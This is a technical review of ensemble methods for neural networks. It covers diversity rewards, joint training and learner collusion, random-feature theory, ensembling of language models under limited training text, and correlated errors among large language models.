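To see whether these networks had learned different features, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the internal features of two networks, kept those that varied most and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier needed 2,304 features on average to reach 76 percent accuracy when the networks differed only in their random start, but 512 when they had learned from different data. This fits the idea that ensembles combine different features, although a network trained on far more data may also have better features.

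### Larger networks and unfamiliar inputs

The differences between separate runs can shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty, which ensembles measure by the spread of their members' predictions, collapses as models become more complex. Kirsch proposes that a large network already acts like an ensemble of smaller ones. If so, each large network has already averaged out much of the variation, so combining several removes less, which would fit the low DER of wide interpolating networks.

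Networks that perform almost equally well on data like their training data can still differ greatly on other data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech recognition model that differed only in their random seed. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like the training data, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a different collection. The models' error rates on the first set of recordings did not predict their error rates on Common Voice.

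The study compared single models, not ensembles, but such a spread matters when comparing an ensemble with its members. On unfamiliar inputs, a deep ensemble can do much better than its average member and still do worse than its best one. Test results on familiar data may not show which member is best.

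## Does training deep networks to disagree improve the ensemble?

The members of a standard deep ensemble train separately, so their differences come from chance. Researchers have tried training the members together and rewarding them for making different predictions. This often improves ensembles of small networks, but it usually harms ensembles of the large networks that people use in practice.

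### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao developed negative correlation learning in the late 1990s. All M networks train at the same time, and each has an extra term in its loss that rewards it for moving away from the ensemble's average prediction. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, analyzed the method for networks that predict a number. They showed that each training step treats the following quantity as network i's error:

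(fᵢ − y) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here fᵢ is the network's prediction, y the correct value, f̄ the ensemble's prediction and λ the strength of the reward. When λ is 0, each network corrects only its own error, as it would if the networks were trained separately. When λ is 1, fᵢ cancels and leaves f̄ − y, so every network corrects the ensemble's error.

In an earlier example, three models predicted 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 when the correct value was 1. If the second model is trained separately, its error is −0.1 and its prediction stops changing once it reaches 1. With λ = 1, all three models are trained on the error of their average, −0.3, so the second model's prediction keeps rising past 1 as long as the average is below 1.

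Liu and Yao derived their formula by assuming that f̄ stays constant when one network's prediction changes, but then used an identity that contradicts this assumption. Brown and colleagues found that the formula is still, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the difference between the members' average squared loss and λ times the ambiguity. The method therefore adjusts the balance between the two parts of the ambiguity decomposition.

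Negative correlation learning worked well on some problems. One task was to predict a chemical property of 6,912 compounds. An ensemble of twelve networks, each with six hidden units, had a squared error on test data of 0.769 when the networks were trained separately and 0.587 when they were trained with this method. The best λ was about 0.92, which is close to training the whole ensemble as one network. However, bagging and boosting did better on Boston house prices.

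The gains were largest for large ensembles of very simple networks and shrank as the networks got larger. On the chemical data, six networks with two hidden units each did as well with the reward for disagreement as six much more complex ones. A network with two hidden units can't fit a complicated function by itself, but several can fit it together if each makes up for what the others miss.

*Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (Reeve and Brown, 2018) describes diversity as "inverse regularisation". Regularization restricts how closely a model can fit its data, and rewarding diversity loosens that restriction. This should help networks that are too simple for their task. Modern deep networks can usually fit their training data without help, so they have less to gain.

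### From separate to joint training

Abe and colleagues' objective, described earlier, was the members' average loss plus γ times the Jensen gap. The average loss is the ensemble's loss plus the gap, so we can also write the objective as:

training loss = ensemble's loss + (γ + 1) × Jensen gap

As before, γ = 0 means separate training, and negative values reward diversity. At γ = −1 the second term disappears, and training minimizes the ensemble's loss as if it were one model. This is called joint training. For squared loss, the Jensen gap is the ambiguity and γ is −λ. Papers use different symbols for this setting, but all values below are for γ.

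When γ is below −1, the models can lower the training loss without limit by moving their predictions further apart. Suppose two models predict 1,000 and −1,000 when the correct value is 0. The ensemble's average is exactly right, but the gap between the models' average squared error and the ensemble's is a million, and widening that gap lowers the loss. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, proved that the same problem arises for a wide range of losses, including cross-entropy.

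Joint training looks like the obvious choice, because it minimizes the same loss that we use to judge the ensemble. The experiments show otherwise.

### Results from 574 ensembles

Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and ensembles of three on ImageNet. Their small networks were ResNet 8 and LeNet, an early image network. The large ones were ResNet 18, ResNet 34, VGG 11, WideResNet and DenseNet.

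They rewarded or penalized diversity with four measures. The first was the Jensen gap. The second was the variance of the probabilities that members give to the correct class, which Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021) derived in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* from a theory linking diversity to an ensemble's error on new data. The other two used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart probability distributions are without using the label. One compares each member with the average of the rest, and the other compares all members at once.

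Rewarding diversity during training made 73 percent of 86 small-network ensembles more accurate than standard ensembles of the same networks. It made 61 percent of 134 large-network ensembles less accurate and made no significant difference to another 29 percent. The table shows how many ensembles became more or less accurate.

| What the training rewarded | Small networks: better | Small networks: worse | Large networks: better | Large networks: worse |
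|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Divergence of each member from the rest | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |
| Divergence among all members | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |

Some other counts in the paper differ slightly, such as 66 of 85 small-network ensembles improved, but the pattern is the same.

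Penalizing diversity had nearly the opposite effect. It harmed 56 percent of 82 small-network ensembles and helped only 4 percent. Of 149 large-network ensembles, 74 percent did at least as well as standard ones.

On ImageNet, three ResNet 18 networks trained with the Jensen gap objective gave these results:

| γ | Ensemble accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 70.16 |
| −0.5 | 71.10 |
| 0 | 71.49 |
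| 0.1 | 71.37 |

The loss of 1.3 points at γ = −0.9 is large for an ensemble. The difference between the last two rows is small enough that it could be due to chance. Repeated runs would settle this, but training took too many resources to do them.

The percentages depend on which values of γ Abe and colleagues chose to try, because each architecture appears many times with different values. A wider range of strong rewards would probably have produced more failures. The test for a significant difference was also lenient on CIFAR-10, because the standard ensembles it used were different selections of four networks from the same five, which would vary less than ensembles with no networks in common. Neither point is likely to explain why small and large networks gave such different results.

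The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10.1, the separate set of test images, and on a table of measurements used to predict forest type. On the forest data, every strength of the reward helped the smallest networks and harmed the largest. Networks somewhat smaller than the largest did best with a moderate reward.

Even for small networks, diversity may not explain all of the improvement. Some of the small networks trained with a reward were also better individually, so their ensembles would have improved even if the gap had not grown.

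### Why confident networks lose

Large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence. Abe and colleagues argue that extra diversity can only harm such predictions. The table shows this with the probabilities that three members assign to the correct class.

| Members' probabilities | Average loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
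| 0.98, 0.98, 0.60 | 0.184 | 0.025 | 0.159 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.192 | 0.276 | 0.916 |

In the first row, all three members are confident and right. Lowering one member's probability to 0.60 raises the gap by 0.025 but the average loss by 0.164, so the ensemble's loss is nearly eight times as high. Raising the other two can't fully offset the drop, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the members must still average 0.98, they differ most at 1, 1 and 0.94, where the gap is only 0.0004.

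The last two rows show an uncertain prediction. Here one member's probability can rise as far as another's falls, so the gap grows to 0.276 while the ensemble's loss stays the same. Small networks make many more uncertain predictions.

The second row also shows why the choice of baseline matters. Compared with the first row, the gain over the average member's loss rises from 0 to 0.025, but the gain over the best member's loss falls from 0 to about −0.138.

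This arithmetic explains why more diversity would hurt, but not why training produces it on easy images. For any γ of −1 or more, the training loss is lowest when every member is certain of the right answer. The reward for diversity probably weakens the correction to a member that does badly on an image. Suppose two members give the correct class a probability of 0.98 and the third gives it 0.05. By the formulas in Jeffares and colleagues, the gradient on the third member's score for that class is about 0.32 in separate training and 0.02 in joint training. Because the ensemble already does fairly well on this image, joint training does little to correct the third member. If the other two are less reliable on similar new images, the third can't make up for their errors.

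To test their account, Abe and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 test images with the most diverse predictions after training with a reward for diversity, and checked how a standard ensemble classified them. The standard ensemble was right on most of these images, so the reward had spread out many predictions that needed no correction. The same happened with small networks and random forests, so this result alone can't explain why small networks gain from the reward. The explanation also requires large networks to have more confident, correct predictions to lose. For an ensemble of ResNet 50 networks on ImageNet, about 55 percent of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95 percent of those were right.

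The account also predicts that rewarding diversity shouldn't harm large networks in regression, where outputs have no upper limit and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues tested this by training WideResNet and DenseNet ensembles on CIFAR images with squared loss instead of cross-entropy. Rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. This supports the account, although the task was still image classification. Predicting quantities such as prices or temperatures would have been a more direct test.

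Label smoothing gave weaker support. It trains networks toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, which should leave more room for harmless diversity. Smoothing reduced the damage, but performance still fell as the reward grew. Overconfidence may be only part of the problem, or there may have been too little smoothing.

It is less clear why penalizing diversity sometimes helps large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that it reduces variance in the same way as making the networks larger, but they do not test this. They also do not separate the effect of a network's size from the effects of its accuracy and confidence, so we don't know which of the three determines whether rewarding diversity helps.

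### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues found a different problem, which is worst in joint training. They call it "learner collusion". Suppose two models both predict 0.7. If one adds 5 to its prediction and the other subtracts 5, the ambiguity rises from 0 to 25, so the models look extremely diverse, but the ensemble's average prediction is still 0.7.

At γ = −1, such shifts leave the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't keep the members near the correct answer. Separate training would penalize each shifted model heavily. Classifiers that average their logits can also shift them in opposite directions, and those that average probabilities can do so within the limits of 0 and 1.

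To look for collusion, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression data sets and varied γ from 0 to −1. They expected three signs, and found all of them:

- Diversity on test data stayed fairly low for most values of γ, then shot up near −1. It was often much larger than the ensemble's squared error.
- Much of this diversity consisted of constant shifts. Subtracting each member's average deviation from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, typically removed about half the diversity at γ = −1.
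- The members depended on one another. Removing some of them at random greatly increased the error of jointly trained ensembles, because the remaining shifts no longer canceled. It had little effect at other values of γ.

For squared loss, rewarding diversity is the same as training each model toward a target that overcorrects for the ensemble's error, which helps explain the sudden rise. If the correct value is 1 and the ensemble predicts 0.9, the target is 1.1 at γ = −0.75 and 1.9 at γ = −0.99. The target grows without limit as γ approaches −1.

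Collusion does not always make predictions worse, because shifts that cancel on every input leave the ensemble's prediction unchanged. On one of the four data sets, made up of Facebook posts, diversity grew enormously but the ensemble's error barely changed. However, members may learn to cancel each other's errors on the training examples but not on new ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between test loss and training loss grew much larger with joint training than with separate training. The jointly trained networks increased their diversity early in training and reduced their individual errors only later.

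Joint training also did worse on ImageNet with all eight architectures that Jeffares and colleagues tried. The table gives the ensemble accuracy, in percent, for five of them.

| Network | Members | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.1 | 62.7 |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.6 | 60.8 |
| ShuffleNet, half width | 10 | 61.0 | 53.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.3 | 42.7 |

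ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet are compact networks that make many errors on ImageNet. Abe and colleagues' explanation relies on most predictions being confident and right, so it fits these networks poorly. Collusion is a more plausible explanation because it doesn't require accurate members. The two explanations are compatible, and collusion matters most near γ = −1.

The networks seem not to have been trained as well as they could have been, since five separately trained ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1 percent accuracy here, while three reached 71.5 percent in Abe and colleagues' experiment. But joint training was at least four percentage points less accurate than separate training with every architecture, which is hard to explain by tuning.

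Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by leaving out some members at random for each batch of training examples. If a member's partner may be absent, the member should not learn a shift that only the partner cancels. Diversity did fall, but each network trained on fewer examples and became less accurate, much as in bagging. The two effects canceled out, so the ensemble did not improve.

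### Where rewarding diversity has worked

The best evidence that training networks to disagree improves the ensemble comes from very small networks. In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) trained 256 networks with four hidden units each to classify images of clothing. They averaged the networks' logits, so their objective used the ambiguity instead of the Jensen gap. The ensemble's error rate was 16.3 percent with separate training and 10.3 percent with γ = −0.95.

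That is a large improvement over a standard ensemble. But a single network with 1,024 hidden units, and about as many parameters as the whole ensemble, had an error rate of 10.2 percent. With the reward, the 256 weak networks together did about as well as one ordinary network, which fits the idea that the reward works by adding capacity.

Webb and colleagues also trained DenseNet ensembles on CIFAR-100. The three ensembles used about the same amount of memory, divided among different numbers of networks. The table shows error rates in percent.

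| γ | 16 small networks | 8 medium networks | 4 large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| −0.5 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| −0.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| −1 | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

A moderate reward helped only the smallest networks, and their ensemble still did worse than four large networks trained separately. In another experiment, with 16 simpler image networks per ensemble, the best γ moved steadily toward 0 as the networks grew from 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters.

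Webb and colleagues noticed that in jointly trained ensembles of large networks, one member became accurate while the others stayed poor, which they call "model dominance". One network that fits the training data closely can lower the loss of the whole ensemble, so further training changes the others little. The network that led after three passes through the data always dominated at the end, so the problem is easy to spot early. Jeffares and colleagues regard model dominance as a symptom of collusion. Such an ensemble can greatly outperform its average member simply because most members are poor.

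Stopping just short of joint training avoids some of these problems. The ensemble of 256 tiny networks was as accurate at γ = −0.99 as at γ = −1. When Webb and colleagues removed more than half the members, the ensemble trained at −0.99 kept its accuracy, but the jointly trained one did not. Jeffares and colleagues found that small convolutional networks had their lowest test loss at values between 0 and −1.

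Some apparent successes of joint training came from networks that had in effect trained separately. Dutt, Pellerin and Quénot reported excellent results from training networks together and averaging their log-probabilities. Webb and colleagues examined the code and found that it never rescaled the averaged log-probabilities so that the probabilities would add up to one. Without that step, the ensemble's loss is just the average of its members' losses, so no network's training depended on the others.

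For larger networks, the reported gains are small. Abe and colleagues reviewed 11 studies in which the ensemble members influenced each other's training and used no extra data. Only two reported higher accuracy than a standard deep ensemble on ordinary test data, one by less than one point and the other by less than two. Several of the others had different aims, such as faster computation or resistance to attacks, and did not need higher accuracy to succeed.

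### Disagreeing only on other data

A reward for diversity would be more useful if it applied only where the members might be wrong. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini et al., 2022) attempts something like this by training networks to agree on the labeled training data and disagree on unlabeled inputs from a different source.

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. A network can recognize these cows by the grass alone. If a second set of photographs includes cows on beaches, a network that relies on grass and one that relies on the animal's shape will give different answers on those photographs, though both classify the training photographs correctly. Rewarding disagreement on the second set therefore pushes the networks toward different features without reducing their accuracy on the training set.

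According to Abe and colleagues' review, this raised accuracy by about one point on five of six data sets and by up to ten points on the sixth. The method depends heavily on the second set. If all its photographs are blurry, for instance, a network can keep relying on grass and learn to give a different answer whenever a photograph is blurry. *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges that the method fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

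Another approach is to train each new network with extra weight on the examples that earlier networks got wrong, as boosting does. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that large networks may make few or no training mistakes for the next network to learn from. As the set of mistakes shrinks, the next network is more likely to pick up accidental patterns in it. AdaBoost had a similar problem when Dietterich tested it on data with wrong labels.

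Recent work has not found a general solution. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) studied ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Starting the networks from more widely spread random weights made their outputs more diverse but did not improve the ensemble's images. Weaker models gained more from averaging, and with strong enough models averaging made the images worse. This experiment changed the starting weights instead of rewarding disagreement, and it measured image quality instead of accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

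Gillis and Trappenberg call methods for increasing diversity an active area of research, particularly for ensembles whose members share most of their layers. Those members have fewer ways to differ than separate networks, so rewarding diversity might help them more. For networks in general, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* calls the problem of how to encourage diversity "still quite open".

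## Are diverse networks or stronger networks the better choice?

Rewarding disagreement during training usually makes large networks less accurate. Anyone with several trained networks can get diversity without that loss of accuracy by combining networks of different designs that are about equally good. They could also ignore diversity and combine their strongest networks, or replace the ensemble with one larger network.

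When an ensemble averages probabilities, its loss is the members' average loss minus the Jensen gap. Switching to stronger but more similar members therefore lowers the ensemble's loss if the average loss falls by more than the gap does.

### Choosing from a pool of trained networks

The 2023 comparison of mixed and single-architecture ensembles by Abe and colleagues, described earlier, also tests this. They used 304 networks, with 31 architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and 92 on ImageNet. From these they formed 1,050 mixed and 22 single-architecture ensembles of four networks for CIFAR-10, and 427 mixed ensembles for ImageNet.

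Mixed ensembles did slightly better at equal member loss, but the quality of the members mattered far more. The ensembles with the lowest loss usually had the best members, and their Jensen gaps were very small. Weak architectures such as AlexNet and VGG 11 gave quite different predictions, while strong ones such as ResNet 152 and DenseNet 161 gave nearly the same ones.

The pattern also held on data that differed from the training images. The tests included corrupted ImageNet photographs, a newly collected ImageNet test set, and CINIC10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its test images from ImageNet.

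Suppose four weak, varied networks have an average loss of 0.90 and a gap of 0.30, and four strong, similar ones have an average loss of 0.25 and a gap of 0.05. Subtracting the gap from the average loss gives an ensemble loss of 0.60 for the weak networks and 0.20 for the strong ones. The weak ensemble would need a gap of 0.70 to match the strong one. The strong ensemble could never have a gap of even 0.30, because the gap can't exceed the average loss. This limit explains some of the fall in diversity among strong networks. Weak networks could still have a gap large enough to give them the lower ensemble loss, but in this pool they generally didn't.

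The study only addresses how to choose among networks that are already trained. It did not hold computation equal, and stronger networks often need more of it to train and run. All the networks for each task also learned from the same data set, so the result doesn't cover pairs such as ResNet-50 and ALIGN, where the second network added information from other data.

The strong ensembles still need diversity to gain anything, but someone who ranked the pool by diversity would have picked weak networks and built a worse ensemble.

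### Diversity can rise and then fall with capacity

Abe and colleagues also varied the capacity of one kind of model at a time. With random forests on MNIST, deeper trees made better forests, and the best forest was also the most diverse. This is the classical pattern, in which the ensemble improves even though its members' average loss gets worse.

However, the loss exaggerates the pattern. A fully grown tree often gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0, which makes the cross-entropy infinite if that class is wrong. Abe and colleagues avoided this by adding a constant, apparently 10⁻¹⁰, to every probability. Each confident mistake then has a loss of about 23, so a tree that makes such mistakes on 10 percent of images has an average loss of about 2.3. Averaging many trees removes most of this loss, and the reduction counts as diversity. Deep trees can therefore have a very high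 loss even when they make fewer errors than shallow ones.

As random-feature classifiers grew toward the interpolation threshold, their average loss and diversity both rose, and beyond it both fell. The ensemble improved throughout, because diversity rose faster than average loss before the threshold and average loss fell faster than diversity after it. Theisen and colleagues' disagreement-error ratio (DER) also peaked at the threshold.

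A common explanation is that a classifier near the threshold has barely enough features to fit its examples, so its predictions on new inputs depend heavily on which random features it got. Such classifiers make many errors, but their errors differ, so averaging their predictions removes many of them. The predictions of much wider classifiers depend less on which random features they got.

ResNets on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Abe and colleagues multiplied the width of ResNet 18 by factors from one sixteenth to four, and separately tried seven depths of a related network. Ensembles of larger networks always performed better. As the networks grew, diversity first rose and then fell. It may have peaked at the interpolation threshold, but Abe and colleagues trained these networks with regularization, which makes the threshold hard to locate.

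This helps explain why advice based on decision trees transfers poorly to deep networks. Trees stop growing at the threshold, so they stay in the range where better ensembles are more diverse, but most modern image networks are past that range.

### Can one larger network replace the ensemble?

Dietterich's condition compares an ensemble with its own members, not with a larger network. An ensemble can therefore satisfy the condition and beat every member, yet still be a worse choice than a larger network.

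Kondratyuk and colleagues asked in 2020 when several small networks are more efficient than one large network with the same number of parameters. In 2022, Abe and colleagues cited that work as part of the evidence that the two options often perform about equally well, then tested whether they also improve the same predictions.

An ensemble of four ResNet 18 networks and a single WideResNet 18-4, a wider version of the same design, both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better.

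For each image, Abe and colleagues also calculated how much the ensemble and the large network each improved on a single ResNet 18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because both improvements are measured from the same network, and both have more room to improve on images that network got badly wrong. The controls account for this, and the two improvements were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

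The larger network and the ensemble differed in size. Dern et al. describe the larger network as four times as wide. If that applies to every layer, the network has roughly 16 times the weights of one ResNet 18, or about four times the weights of the ensemble. The experiment shows that a single network can reproduce the ensemble's gains, but not that it does so with fewer resources.

Variety among an ensemble's members doesn't seem to give it an extra advantage on unfamiliar data. Across single networks, accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on shifted ones quite well. Abe and colleagues fitted one line to this relationship for single networks and another for ensembles, and the lines were almost identical. Ensembles did better on shifted data by about as much as their accuracy on familiar data would predict, even when they mixed architectures.

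Abe and colleagues still call deep ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, and they note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

### A theory for very large models

Dern et al. tried to prove that ensembles of very large models have no special advantage. They studied random-feature models, which predict a number by taking a weighted sum of the outputs of D fixed random functions, called features. The members of an ensemble learn from the same N examples and differ only in their random features.

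The analysis assumes that D is greater than N, so that each model can fit its training data exactly. Of the many weightings that fit exactly, training yields the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Two technical assumptions limit how often extreme feature values occur and ensure that an exact fit is always possible. ReLU, a very common function in neural networks, violates the exact-fit assumption, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to ReLU satisfy it.

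The main theorem states that, under these assumptions, the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same prediction on every input as one model with infinitely many features. The members' size doesn't matter as long as D stays above N.

The proof splits each member's prediction into the infinitely wide model's prediction and a deviation, then uses the claim that the deviations average to zero. That claim holds if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, but a small example shows that the stated assumptions don't guarantee it.

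Suppose there is one training example, with a correct value of 1. Each random feature is equally likely to have one of two pairs of values:

- 1 on the training input and 2 on a new input
- 2 on the training input and −1 on the new input

The product of the two values is 2 or −2, which averages to zero, so the infinitely wide model predicts 0 on the new input. For a member with finitely many features, the prediction is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the squared training values. With two features, there are three possible results:

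| Values on the training input | Probability | Prediction on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 4/2 = 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0/5 = 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.25 | −4/8 = −0.5 |

The average prediction is 0.375, so the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model disagree even though the example meets both technical assumptions. The theorem's error matters little when the members are wide. With 200 features each, the average prediction in this example would be about 0.002. Dern et al. mostly used members of that size in their random-feature experiments and usually saw no visible difference between a very large ensemble and the infinitely wide model.

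Nobody can train an infinite ensemble, so the more useful comparison is between M models with D features each and one model with all M × D features. Dern et al. bound the difference between their predictions, but the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as the models get wider, so it doesn't prove that the two become equivalent.

In their formula for Gaussian features, a model's expected squared distance from the infinitely wide model is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), and averaging M models divides this by M. The table compares four small models with one large one for 12 training examples, omitting their shared constant.

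| Features per small model | Average of four small models | One model with all the features |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/748 | 1/787 |
| 20 | 1/28 | 1/67 |

The ensemble's expected squared distance is about 5 percent larger than the single model's when each member has 200 features, and more than twice as large when each has 20. The ensemble and the single model are nearly equivalent only when every member is well past the interpolation threshold, and splitting the features never helps in this setting.

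Dern et al. also trained small neural networks on 12,000 records of California house prices. Ensembles had about the same test error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters. Predictions varied less from one ensemble to another than from one large network to another, which didn't fit the theory. Dern et al. suspect that large networks are less stable to train, but did not investigate this.

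In this theory, the spread of the members' predictions measures how far they are from a model with more capacity. The members make different errors, and averaging their predictions helps, but a larger model would get the same benefit. The theory covers models with fixed features and little or no regularization, while deep networks learn their features and often train with considerable regularization.

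### Language models with limited training text

The best evidence for ensembles comes from language models whose training is limited by the amount of text rather than by computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) start from estimates that the computation used to train such models grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3 percent. They ask how best to use a fixed amount of text when computation is unlimited.

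Every model trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss is the cross-entropy for predicting the next token of text not used in training. With standard settings, repeating the text more times or making the model larger eventually increased this loss, because the models overfitted.

Comparing ensembles with such poorly tuned single models would have been unfair, so Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the number of passes through the text and the weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps weights small. The best weight decay was up to about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, larger models did keep getting better. The researchers then fitted a curve to the losses at four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model.

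The members of each ensemble differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text, and the ensemble averaged their logits.

| Model or ensemble | Loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, standard settings | 3.75 | Measured |
| One model with 300 million parameters, tuned | 3.57 | Measured |
| Eight models with 300 million parameters each | 3.32 | Measured |
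| One model of unlimited size, tuned | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of 300-million models, tuned singly | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The eight models apparently used the settings chosen for ensembles, since their loss is already below 3.34. Their loss is 0.25 lower than that of the best single model of the same size, so the geometric mean of the probabilities they give to the correct next token is about 28 percent higher.

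An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models also had a lower loss than a single model with the same total of 2.4 billion parameters, whose loss is estimated from the fitted curve at about 3.45. Even three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

That estimate is the weakest part of the comparison, because the largest single model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Repeating the fit with three random seeds moved the estimate by at most 0.02, but this checks for noise, not whether the curve has the right shape. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that a popular family of scaling curves fits poorly when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. The criticism doesn't apply directly, because those curves add separate terms for model size and amount of data, whereas Kim and colleagues fitted a new curve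 for each amount of data. It is still a reason to trust the measured losses more than the estimated limits.

### Weaker members, stronger members

Kim and colleagues found that members of a large ensemble should make about twice as many passes through the text as is best for a single model, with half the weight decay. Each model then overfits more and is worse alone, but the estimated limit for the ensemble falls from 3.34 to 3.27. Giving up some individual quality improves the ensemble here, as it does with decision trees.

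They suggest that overfitted members may learn more varied features, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view account, but they did not measure diversity or test this explanation. The result also doesn't contradict the failed attempts to train members to disagree, because these members were trained separately, without any reward for disagreeing.

Members can also be too weak. Even an ensemble of unlimited models with 150 million parameters each would have a higher loss than one model of unlimited size, whose loss is estimated at 3.43. Larger members reduced the lowest loss an ensemble could reach, so increasing both the size and the number of models worked best.

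Kim and colleagues tested whether a single model could do as well as the ensemble of eight with better training. They had the ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size, and its loss of 3.36 kept about 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. As with Allen-Zhu and Li's distilled image networks, one small model can retain most of what the ensemble learned.

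The gains also appeared in mathematics tests. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of problems.

| Models | Tokens of mathematical text | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| 2 | 4 billion | 38.8 |
| 4 | 4 billion | 40.4 |
| 8 | 4 billion | 40.6 |
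| 1, with the original settings | 73 billion | 39.2 |

Four models trained on a small part of the data did slightly better than one trained on all 73 billion tokens. Going from four models to eight added almost nothing. The single model was trained without the improved settings used for the ensemble, so the comparison overstates how much data an ensemble can replace.

### When there is enough text

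*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) calls ensembling promising for training on limited data. It also criticizes earlier recommendations because they relied on the same training settings at every model size, which can make either diverse or stronger networks look worse than they are.

With enough text, a single larger model usually still outperforms an ensemble. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles with larger single models, once with the same training data and once with the same total training compute. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, although the equal-compute curves came from fitted formulas rather than from training every model.

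The gap narrowed because the spread among ensemble members accounted for a growing share of the language models' avoidable loss as the models grew. The rest of the loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. In the image networks, diversity itself fell with size, but the two findings are compatible. If the avoidable loss falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and the part due to spread falls from 0.2 to 0.12, diversity has fallen, but its share has risen from 20 to 30 percent.

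Averaging may therefore become more competitive for very large models even as their predictions become more alike. For now, someone with plenty of text and a fixed training budget would usually do better to train one larger model, even though an ensemble of smaller models would beat each of its members.

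## Does a vote of language models beat the best one?

Language models can differ by tens of percentage points on the same test, unlike the networks in a deep ensemble, which makes it much harder for a vote to beat the best one. Large comparisons have also found that the models' errors overlap heavily, especially among the most accurate models, even though they come from companies with different training methods and data.

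### Strong models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The models' published answers came from two leaderboards, one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other, Helm, at Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
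|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They then fitted a regression to see which pairs agreed most. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74 percent. The same change adds only 5 points on the Hugging Face data, where sharing a developer adds about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the more accurate models again differed from human ratings in more similar ways.

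Shared wrong answers hurt a vote more than scattered ones. If two of five models are right and the other three each choose a different wrong answer, the right answer wins with two votes. If the other three choose the same wrong answer, the right answer loses three to two.

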